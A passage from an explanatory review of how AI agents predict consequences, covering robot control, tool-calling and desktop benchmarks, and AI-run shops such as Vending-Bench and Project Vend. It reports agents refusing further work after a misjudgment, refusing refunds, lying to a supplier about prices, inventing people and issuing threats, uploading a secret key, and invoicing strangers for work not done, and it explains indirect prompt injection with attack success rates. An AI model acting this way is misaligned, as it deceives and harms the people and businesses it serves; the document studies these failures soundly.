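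Performance on real robots is lower but rising quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% on 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, each repeated 30 times, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot-evaluation company Playground, ranks two language models above every dedicated robot controller. The better of the two fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks on a set of real robots, taking about 30 minutes and $115 per success. Playground calculates that this could reach nine in ten within a year, but the calculation extrapolates from three months of unusually fast progress.

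### Is a separate simulator necessary?

These results count against the strong claim that robots need a separate world model to choose their actions. A language model that controls a robot by writing code has no separate simulator unless it writes one, and vision-language-action models go straight from images to movements. Either kind of model may still have learned, within its own weights, to predict physical effects, as Sutskever would expect. Playground found that models that are better at coding are generally better at controlling robots. The newest top-scoring models control robots much better than their coding skill would predict, and Playground suggests that their developers may have trained them specifically for robots.

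Simulators are still very useful before a robot acts. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Google used another of its models to generate simulated training data from real scenes. Artificial Analysis could run hundreds of attempts because its humanoid was simulated. These uses are closer to that of Dreamer 4's simulator, which trains a policy and is then no longer needed, than to that of V-JEPA 2's, which the robot consults before every movement.

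The case for consulting a learned simulator is strongest when a robot run by a language model must act quickly or cannot retry. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that language models respond slowly because they need time to think and often run on distant servers. A small predictor such as LeWAM's can compare many movements quickly. Language models also rely heavily on retrying. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that when an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, the good result came after five attempts. Retrying is not possible in tasks such as catching a falling glass.

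## Calling software tools and operating a computer

Most agents act on software rather than physical objects. They call tools, such as a function that issues a refund, or operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Software is more predictable than soft objects such as towels, but an agent usually sees little of the database or file system that its actions change. By mid-2026, the best models completed more than 80% of short desktop tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 44% of a newer set of tasks that typically take people well over an hour.

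### One complete tool call

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in an imitation online shop. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, the customer wants whichever saves more money.

Before the conversation starts, the harness places a description of each tool in the model's context window. In simplified form, one of them is:

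```
return_delivered_order_items
Purpose: return items from a delivered order
Inputs: order_id, item_ids, payment_method_id
```

The model first calls tools that only read the database. It learns that returning the bottle would save $54.04 and the exchanges would save $41.64. Once the customer has agreed to the return, the model writes a request:

```
{"tool": "return_delivered_order_items",
 "arguments": {"item_ids": ["2366567022"],
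               "payment_method_id": "credit_card_1061405",
               "order_id": "#W2890441"}}
```

At this point nothing has changed in the shop, because the request is only text. The harness recognises the format and runs an ordinary Python function with these inputs. The function checks them, changes the order's status and returns a result, which the harness adds to the context window:

```
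{"order_id": "#W2890441", "status": "return requested"}
```

The model then runs again and might confirm the refund to the customer. If it also tried to make the exchange, the exchange function would return an error because the order's status was no longer "delivered".

To choose well, the agent has to predict that a return rules out a later exchange. This rule appears in the shop's written policy, which the harness also puts in the context window, but not in the tool's inputs. An agent that made the exchange first would see no error message at that point, but the customer would save $12.40 less.

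### How models learned to call tools

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes two systems from 2023 that set the pattern for tool use. Toolformer trained a model to decide when to call a calculator or a search engine, largely without human labels. It inserted trial calls into ordinary text, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on them. ReAct had a model repeat a loop of writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result, and most agents still run some version of this loop.

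On τ-bench, the strongest models of 2024 scored higher when they called tools in the fixed format they had been trained to use than when they wrote ReAct-style text. Text-based agents did better when they wrote out a thought before each action than when they only acted.

A model trained to imitate good examples learns what a correct tool call looks like but gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning can provide that practice, using software to check the result of each attempt. *MUA-RL* (2025) applies this method to tasks where the agent must also talk with a user over several turns.

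Such training can build expectations about tools into the weights, but it doesn't cover a company's private tools. To use those, a model depends on descriptions that somebody has to supply in a form the harness can use. If ten harnesses each needed a custom connection to each of 50 services, developers would have to write 500. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, reduces this to one connector per harness and one per service, or 60 in all. It standardises how a harness requests a list of a service's tools, how the service describes their names, purposes and inputs, and how the two exchange calls and results. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, an agent operates a desktop by sending clicks and keystrokes to an MCP server on that computer.

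The protocol does not ensure that a tool's description is accurate or mentions every side effect. It also makes tools easy to connect, so developers can easily give a model too many. *ToolMATH* (2026) tested models after adding tools that resembled the right one or removing the right one. In these tests, models made a wider range of other errors along with errors in choosing a tool.

### A simulated customer and a company policy

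τ-bench has 115 tasks in the shop and 50 at an imitation airline. A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer according to a script that the agent cannot see. The script gives enough detail about the customer's wishes that the policy allows only one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the correct final state. It also checks that the agent told the customer any required facts, such as the two savings in the example.

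This check is fast and objective, but it misses some mistakes. An agent that returned the bottle without the customer's consent would violate the shop's policy and still pass.

When the benchmark was released in 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Claude 3 Opus completed 44% and 35%, and Llama 3 70B completed less than 15% of either. Yao and colleagues read 40 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop and attributed 36 to the agent. Just over half of these 36 involved a wrong input to a tool or wrong information for the customer. In a quarter, the agent made a wrong decision, and in the rest it completed only part of a request.

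The wrong decisions have the clearest connection to world models. One customer wanted to exchange two items, but the policy allowed only one call to the exchange tool per order, so the agent had to collect all the items first. GPT-4o exchanged one item and then could not exchange the other. It had the rule in its context window but did not use it to predict that the first call would rule out a second. The connection is weaker in other cases, such as when GPT-4o picked the wrong lamp from a complicated inventory because it misjudged which product matched the request, not what the tool would do.

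Yao and colleagues also removed the policy to see how much the agents relied on it. In the shop, GPT-4o's score fell only from 61% to 57%, so what it already knew about shops was mostly enough. At the airline, where the rules about baggage and payment are less obvious, its score fell from 33% to 11%. GPT-3.5's airline score was 11% with the rules and 10% without them, which suggests that it made little use of them.

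### Succeeding every time

A company that handles thousands of similar requests needs an agent that succeeds consistently. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate is

pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task. There are six ways to choose two of the four attempts, and in three of them both attempts succeeded, so the estimate of pass² for this task is 3/6, or 50%. Squaring the success rate of 75% would give 56%, and that shortcut is too high on average when the number of attempts is small.

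The measure separates two agents that have the same average success rate:

| Agent | One attempt | All of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance of success on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The second agent is much easier to use because a company can find out which tasks the agent fails and give those to staff, whereas the first agent can fail at any task.

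GPT-4o fell between these extremes. Its pass⁸ on the shop tasks was just under 25%. With the same 61% chance of success on every task, it would have scored about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time. The attempts differed mainly because the simulated customer phrased things differently, which should not affect a reliable agent.

By 2026, leading models had improved so much that τ-bench no longer distinguished them well. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) lists it among increasingly saturated benchmarks. But higher average scores do not guarantee consistency. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

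### Errors and gaps in τ-bench

Yao and colleagues read 40 failures on τ-bench and found that four came from typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's script rather than mistakes by the agent. They then corrected those problems. They had also refined the scripts by watching GPT-4 Turbo attempt the tasks, which may have slightly biased the benchmark towards wording that model handled well.

The simulated customer can also make mistakes. In the lamp example, it accepted the agent's recommendation without checking the lamp's features. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers are careless too, and that an agent should handle them. That is reasonable for a test of customer service, but the score then depends partly on the model that plays the customer. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports two further criticisms: the benchmark covers few kinds of business, and simulated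 users may be more predictable than people.

Later versions address some of this. According to *MUA-RL*, τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can use tools too, as in technical support. The customer can then change the state, so the agent has to keep track of what the customer has done. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, which gives the simulated customers different personalities and adds telecom and remote healthcare, for a total of 218 tasks.

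### Operating a desktop

Many programs have no tools that an agent can call, so the agent has to operate them through the screen, as a person does. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks of this kind in common programs, including a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The agent receives a screenshot and writes an action such as click(300, 540), which clicks the point 300 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top. Software carries out the action in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset, and takes another screenshot. At the end, a script written for the task checks the result. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks whether the browser still has any.

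A screenshot may show that a document is open but not where the file is saved or whether another program has changed it. The agent therefore has to remember or infer facts it cannot see, as the robot did with the locked door.

In 2024, people completed 72.36% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, and the best model completed 12.24%. Models often clicked in the wrong place, repeated actions that had not worked and could not deal with unexpected windows. In July 2025, the benchmark's developers fixed faulty tasks that users had reported and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on this version. The human baseline comes from the original tasks, so it is not exactly comparable with this score, but models have improved greatly in two years.

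There are two main reasons not to conclude that agents can do most office work. The tasks are short, with a median of about two minutes for a person, and usually involve only one program. The scores also contain errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 57 attempts that OSWorld-Verified had scored as failures and found that ten of those verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. In eight cases, the agent had found a valid solution that the scoring script did not recognise. In the other two, the task was broken. For example, one task required the agent to display the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery.

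For a model that scores 83.5%, correcting 17.5% of its failures would add about three percentage points. The true correction could be larger, because better agents have fewer genuine failures while the faulty tasks remain. It could also be smaller, because Dong and colleagues looked only at failures and did not check how often a script accepts a wrong result.

One study classified 122 genuine failures across five benchmarks of web and desktop use by the earliest mistake that made success impossible. Poor planning and failure to check results together far outnumbered errors in carrying out an action, such as clicking the wrong button. One common failure was repeating an action that had changed nothing. Here the agent has a workable plan but does not notice that the screen does not show what it expected.

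### Longer workflows on a changing desktop

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) presents a much harder successor from the same laboratory, with 108 tasks. They take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original tasks. They run on imitation versions of email, banking and other services so researchers can control what happens.

In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must follow a PDF guide, collect receipts from an email account, match them to bank charges and find the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, a role played by a language model.

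Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains the benchmark's two scores. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent passes, and the other score is the share of tasks in which it passes all of them. Small risks of error compound over that many checkpoints, as they do in long puzzles, so an agent can have a high partial score and still complete few tasks.

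The table shows results with up to 500 steps per task. The first four rows come from *OSWORLD 2.0* and the last from the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | – |

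Opus 5 completed 44.3% of tasks, more than twice the 20.6% that Opus 4.8 completed. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. OpenAI's figures probably include partial credit, since otherwise even GPT-5.6 Sol would be more than 20 points ahead of Opus 5, so they should not be compared with the completion rates for the Opus models.

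The analysis of the June models is unusually informative about world models. For each of ten kinds of difficulty, the researchers checked whether an agent failed because of it or never reached it. The agents did worst where they had to infer unstated facts, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting sources or notice changes during the task. They performed individual actions well but could not "hold a task-level model together" over a long task. They often missed new messages, or guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. They succeeded less often as tasks grew longer, and the models in this comparison completed none of the tasks that take people more than 163 minutes.

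Some agents harmed the user while making progress. One noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files and ran out of space. It had enough information to foresee the problem. Another uploaded a software project that had a secret access key in one of its files. The agent either did not know the key was there or did not consider what uploading the whole project would reveal.

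Some of these failures may not be failures of prediction, since an agent that forgets an instruction may still predict exactly what each click will do. Some agents also do much of their work without the screen. Code, files and direct requests to services took up 78% of GPT-5.5's effort, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between those and the screen. Working with files directly can be faster and more exact, but an agent may then miss a condition that appears only on the screen. The score therefore measures whether an agent can get office work done on a computer, not exactly whether it can operate a desktop.

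### When agents skip a tool or ignore its result

An end score does not show whether an agent failed to call a tool or called it and misused the result. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, separates these failures with 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from what the model is likely to remember. For example, it might return an unexpected share price. The other 250 questions need no tool. There are four types of failure:

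- The model never calls the tool it needs.
- It calls the tool but does not use the result in its answer.
- It calls the tool but adds invented details to the result.
- It calls a tool for a question that needs none.

The first four columns of figures cover the questions that need a tool, and the last covers those that do not.

| Model | Correct use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Invented details | Unneeded call |
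|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Grok-4.3 had the best score of the 19 models. Like most of the others, it failed mainly by not calling the tool at all. A small model outside the main ranking, glm-4-9b, sometimes cited a tool it had never called. The two Llama models called tools for most questions that needed none. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about as large as the bigger Llama model, made no unneeded calls, so size does not explain the difference.

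A model may skip a tool because it wrongly predicts that the tool would return what the model already remembers. The experiment cannot confirm this because it observes only what models do. Ignoring a result is closer to the failure that Upreti and colleagues described, in which an agent keeps a belief after a tool has contradicted it. Excluding the Llama models, the median rate of ignored results under a simple automatic check was 12% in finance and under 1% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered prices compete with the returned ones.

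The benchmark counts the tool's output as always correct, but real tools sometimes return outdated or faulty data, and a careful agent might report a surprising value and say that it looks wrong. The benchmark also allows only one round of tool use, limits answer length, and includes none of the strongest models of late 2026. It is therefore better evidence that these failures are distinct than of how often they occur in current agents.

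### Requirements that nobody states

People's requests leave out much of what they want because they expect others to work it out. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 such requests, most of which involve settings and apps on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each.

Connecting the AirPods is not enough. Stereo sound sends different audio to each ear, so the agent has to switch on mono audio. The balance is also set far to the right, which would leave one listener with very quiet sound. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again. A successful run took eight calls:

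1. List the audio devices.
2. Pair the colleague's AirPods.
3. Check which device is connected.
4. Connect the colleague's AirPods.
5. Read the audio settings.
6. Switch on mono audio.
7. Move the balance from 0.85 to 0.5, the centre.
8. Play the podcast.

In this example, predicting consequences means imagining what the second listener will hear, which gives the agent a reason to check the settings. If it follows only the literal request, it can stop after the fourth call.

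GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every requirement in 48.3% of cases, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 39.5%. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5 scored 44.9% and GPT-5.1 only 20.5%. In 156 attempts that met some requirements but not all, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found three common mistakes. Agents acted without first looking for relevant facts, switched on a feature without adjusting the settings it depends on, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary. The first is mainly a failure to explore, while the other two more often involve a wrong or missing prediction about what a change will affect.

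The low scores partly reflect how the test was built. The researchers kept a request only if at least one leading model failed it and another passed, so the results do not mean that agents mishandle half of all ordinary requests. The agents also could not ask the user questions, which would sometimes be sensible. People's unstated expectations also vary, although two reviewers had to agree with the person who wrote each case.

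Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phone from a written specification and gave consistent results in 98.6% of repeated tests. Here too a language model serves as a text simulator, but the specification defines what each action changes, so the model does not have to infer how the phone works.

### Six kinds of failure

Albayaydh and colleagues sorted the failures reported in 27 papers, covering 19 benchmarks, into six groups. Their examples suggest that failures are strongly connected to wrong predictions in some groups and unconnected in at least one, although they did not sort the failures on this basis.

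| Group | Example | Role of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Inventing a missing input instead of asking for it | Some errors come from wrong expectations about a tool, others from faulty formatting |
| Planning | Meeting each condition of a trip separately but not all at once | Strong, since each choice affects which later choices are possible |
| Long tasks | Rereading files and repeating calls that have failed | Partial, since the agent may have lost the facts on which its predictions depend |
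| Teams of agents | Failing to pass on information | Partial, since agents may wrongly assume what others know or will do |
| Safety | Acting on an unsafe assumption | Strong where the agent overlooks a consequence, weak where it obeys the wrong person |
| Measurement | Tests that accept wrong solutions | None, since the fault lies in the test |

The evidence on planning fits the earlier results from Blocksworld. On a travel-planning benchmark, GPT-4 produced a plan that met every condition only 0.6% of the time, although it did far better on individual conditions. OpenAI's o1-preview reached about 10%, and the best system with an external checker reached about 65%.

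Albayaydh and colleagues also describe improvement in choosing a single tool, in short web tasks and in well-specified programming. Many of their figures are for models from 2023 to 2025, so the taxonomy is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a measure of current agents. A failure in one of the six groups can also cause a failure in another. For example, an invented input may ruin a plan, and the agent may discover this only many steps later.

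### Mistaking data for instructions

A tool result can contain text that looks like an instruction. For example, an agent might read an email containing a request for private files and treat the request as coming from its user. The user's instructions and tool results both reach the model as text in the same context window, so the model has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should not. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this weakness indirect prompt injection.

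This is mainly a failure to distinguish data from authorized instructions. An agent could predict exactly what sending the files would do and still send them because it believes the user wants it to. A better world model would help only if it included who wrote the text and why.

Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2024 test with 1,054 cases, in which an agent using GPT-4 followed such instructions about 24% of the time, or 47% when the attacker worded them more forcefully. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures do not indicate how often current agents are fooled. Models trained against such attacks already did considerably better, though they still failed in some cases. Even a low rate matters for an agent that reads a lot of untrusted text, because it may encounter many attacks.

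## A language model running a shop

An agent that runs a shop has to keep track for months of what it has ordered, paid and promised, whereas a customer-service task ends after one conversation. Vending-Bench tests this with a simulated vending-machine business, and Project Vend tested it with a real shop in Anthropic's offices. In 2025, agents in the simulation often failed because they misjudged one fact about the business and made further mistakes as a result. By late 2026, the best models ran the simulated business steadily for a year, but agents in charge of real shops still made basic errors about those shops.

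### Five hundred dollars and a vending machine

Backlund and Petersson built a simulated vending machine business at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, and describe it in *Vending-Bench* (2025). The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders by email and waits a few days for delivery. It instructs a second agent to stock the machine, collect the cash and set prices. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, except for one tool that skips to the next morning.

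A formula determines how much customers buy. Each product has a reference price, a normal level of sales at that price and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose the agent buys drinks for $1 each and sells ten a day at $2, for a daily profit of $10. With an elasticity of −1, raising the price by 20% cuts sales to eight and lifts profit to $11.20. With an elasticity of −2, sales fall to six and profit drops to $8.40. The agent is not given these settings and has to infer them from sales that also vary with the weather, season and day of the week.

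The score was the agent's final net worth, counting cash and unsold goods at wholesale prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The context window held the latest 30,000 tokens, and the agent could store notes outside it. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person who knew nothing about the task played for five hours with the same tools.

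| | Average net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | still selling on day 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |

Results varied hugely between runs, which the averages do not show. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the stock and average daily sales of each product and noticed that weekends were busier, which the human player missed. In its worst run, it sold nothing. The human baseline is only a rough guide because it comes from one person and covers just 67 days. o3-mini's slightly higher total came from selling for longer, so it does not show that o3-mini ran the business better.

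### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most of the breakdowns began in the same way. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed on that morning that the goods had arrived, although they could come later in the day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run shows how the mistake grew:

1. The agent ordered the machine restocked, and the second agent reported that the goods were missing.
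2. Instead of checking again later, it concluded that the system had failed.
3. It also misremembered the bankruptcy rule as ten days without sales, so it expected the business to collapse within a day.
4. It sent emails announcing that the business had closed. This had no effect in the simulation, so the $2 fee continued.
5. It took the fee for theft, reported a cybercrime to the FBI and refused to do any more work.

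The agent still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. Waiting a few hours would have solved the original problem.

The agent's first error was a small one, failing to distinguish goods in transit from goods in storage. It should then have inferred from the continuing fee that the business was still open, but it explained the fee in a way that preserved its earlier conclusion that the business had closed. This is the failure that Upreti and colleagues described. The agent's alarmed emails probably made recovery harder, because they stayed in the context window.

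Other models went wrong at the same point. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and accused the wholesaler of keeping its money. It eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50 and allowed one second for payment. Models rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did. After giving up for hundreds of messages, it reread a delivery email, noticed that the email was dated after the failed attempt to restock, and began selling again.

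### Testing whether memory was to blame

Once the memory is full, the agent loses its oldest messages. To test whether this caused the breakdowns, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation was only 0.17, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that a growing input could not by itself explain the decline.

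The correlation is weak support for this because it depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111. The correlation for the other eight models is 0.81. Even that higher figure does not prove that full memory causes failure, since an agent that does more each day may both fill its memory and get into trouble sooner.

The gap between when each model's memory filled and when it stopped selling is better evidence. Haiku typically stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full, so lost messages cannot explain its usual failure. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, so it did not collapse immediately, though a forgotten fact could still have caused harm later. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Storing information was also not enough, since Sonnet wrote a long summary each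 day but never looked one up.

### Claude's first month as a shopkeeper

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a real shop for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment, in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

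The shop lost money for different reasons. Some losses came from wrong beliefs about the business. Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. It also quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which had become an office joke, without finding out what they cost, and sold them at a loss.

Anthropic says that learning and memory were also substantial challenges in this phase. After a customer pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when nearly all customers were employees, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

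Another reason Claudius resumed giving discounts was its readiness to agree with customers. Employees talked it into numerous discount codes, and it gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to please. A better world model would not correct this, because an agent can predict exactly what a discount will cost and still grant it when somebody asks. Some mistakes don't fit any of these causes well. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, saying only that it would keep the request in mind.

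On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team.

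Claudius returned to normal work by way of another false belief. Its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security staff explained that somebody had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the confusion or why it ended. As in the simulation's breakdowns, each invention had to explain the previous one, but one case is not enough to tell how common such confusion is.

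### Procedures, records and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up published in December, covers phase two. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model, and the business expanded to New York and London. Several of the other changes addressed particular causes of the earlier losses:

| Change | Main problem addressed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius always sees what each item cost | Wrong beliefs | No separate figure |
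| It must research price and delivery time before quoting | Wrong beliefs | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waits |
| It has customer records and reminders | Poor records | No separate figure |
| It can collect payment before ordering | Readiness to agree | No separate figure |
| A second agent acts as its manager | Readiness to agree | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |

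Weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed. Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the most effective changes and compares it to bureaucracy, which gives a business a memory that does not depend on any one employee.

The manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, was disappointing, approving about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The plan checkers that Kambhampati recommends avoid this problem because they apply fixed rules. A separate agent that only designed and sold merchandise was more successful, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of work.

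Employees could still mislead both agents. Claudius and its manager welcomed a contract to fix the price of onions months in advance, until somebody told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed without evidence to speak for a whole department. Claudius accepted this, and its readiness to agree then led it to wrongly believe and announce that another employee, Mihir, was the real chief executive.

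Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). In phase two, the agent therefore performed much better with honest customers than with people who set out to exploit it.

### A full simulated year

Andon Labs' successor benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders.

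By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, Claude Opus 5 $11,182 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, though this figure does not come from a person playing the game.

The leading models now rarely collapse partway through a run. Andon Labs finds that they use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in 2025 every model stopped selling before the end of its average run. Newer models probably account for most of the improvement, since they face harder conditions, although the better note-taking tools must also have helped.

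*AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, points out that an agent's final balance does little to explain why it did well or badly. The agent's emails and reasoning explain more. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), models still misremember prices "all the time". The company therefore counts a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

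Some of the false prices were clearly deliberate. Claude Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for each soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. The lie worked as intended, so it shows dishonesty rather than a failure of prediction. Earlier models were too generous to customers, but some models are now not generous enough. Opus 5.5 refused customers refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them.

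A stronger model does not always run the business better. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled the benchmark's paper, including the hidden price settings, and suspected that its suppliers and customers were part of a test. But it bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale discounts.

### Real shops in 2026

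Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. At its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs, according to Fortune (2026). Moneywise reports that Luna failed to schedule any staff for the second day. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but somebody first had to remind it of the attendance policy it had written. Luna had not consulted its own policy, just as Sonnet did not read its own summaries.

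An AI agent running a café in Stockholm made mistakes because it had wrong beliefs about the premises. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the agent, Mona, which ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona suggested using a high-speed oven instead, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The simulated vending machine benchmark does not include a kitchen, so a high score on it does not rule out mistakes like these. The café lost $6,000 under a Gemini model before a GPT model replaced it, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

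Agents that had to start their own businesses did no better. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours. None earned any revenue. Almost all chose to stay idle for most of the time, and one sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had not done.

Andon Labs published a larger trial on December 5. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses for 77 hours with $1,000 per business and no human help, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show that all 15 lost money:

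| Model | Sales in total | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Most human founders would also struggle to make a profit in 77 hours. The trial is also too short to test long-term record-keeping well, because forgotten promises and misremembered prices have little time to cause problems.

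## Software projects and office work that take hours or days

By late 2026, the best AI agents succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person roughly a working week. With their help, one engineer translated a half-million-line program in 11 days. But six recent models fell short of one employer's normal standard on every office task it gave them. How soon an agent can discover its mistakes explains more of this contrast than the length of the work, which explains little.

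### Timing tasks with people

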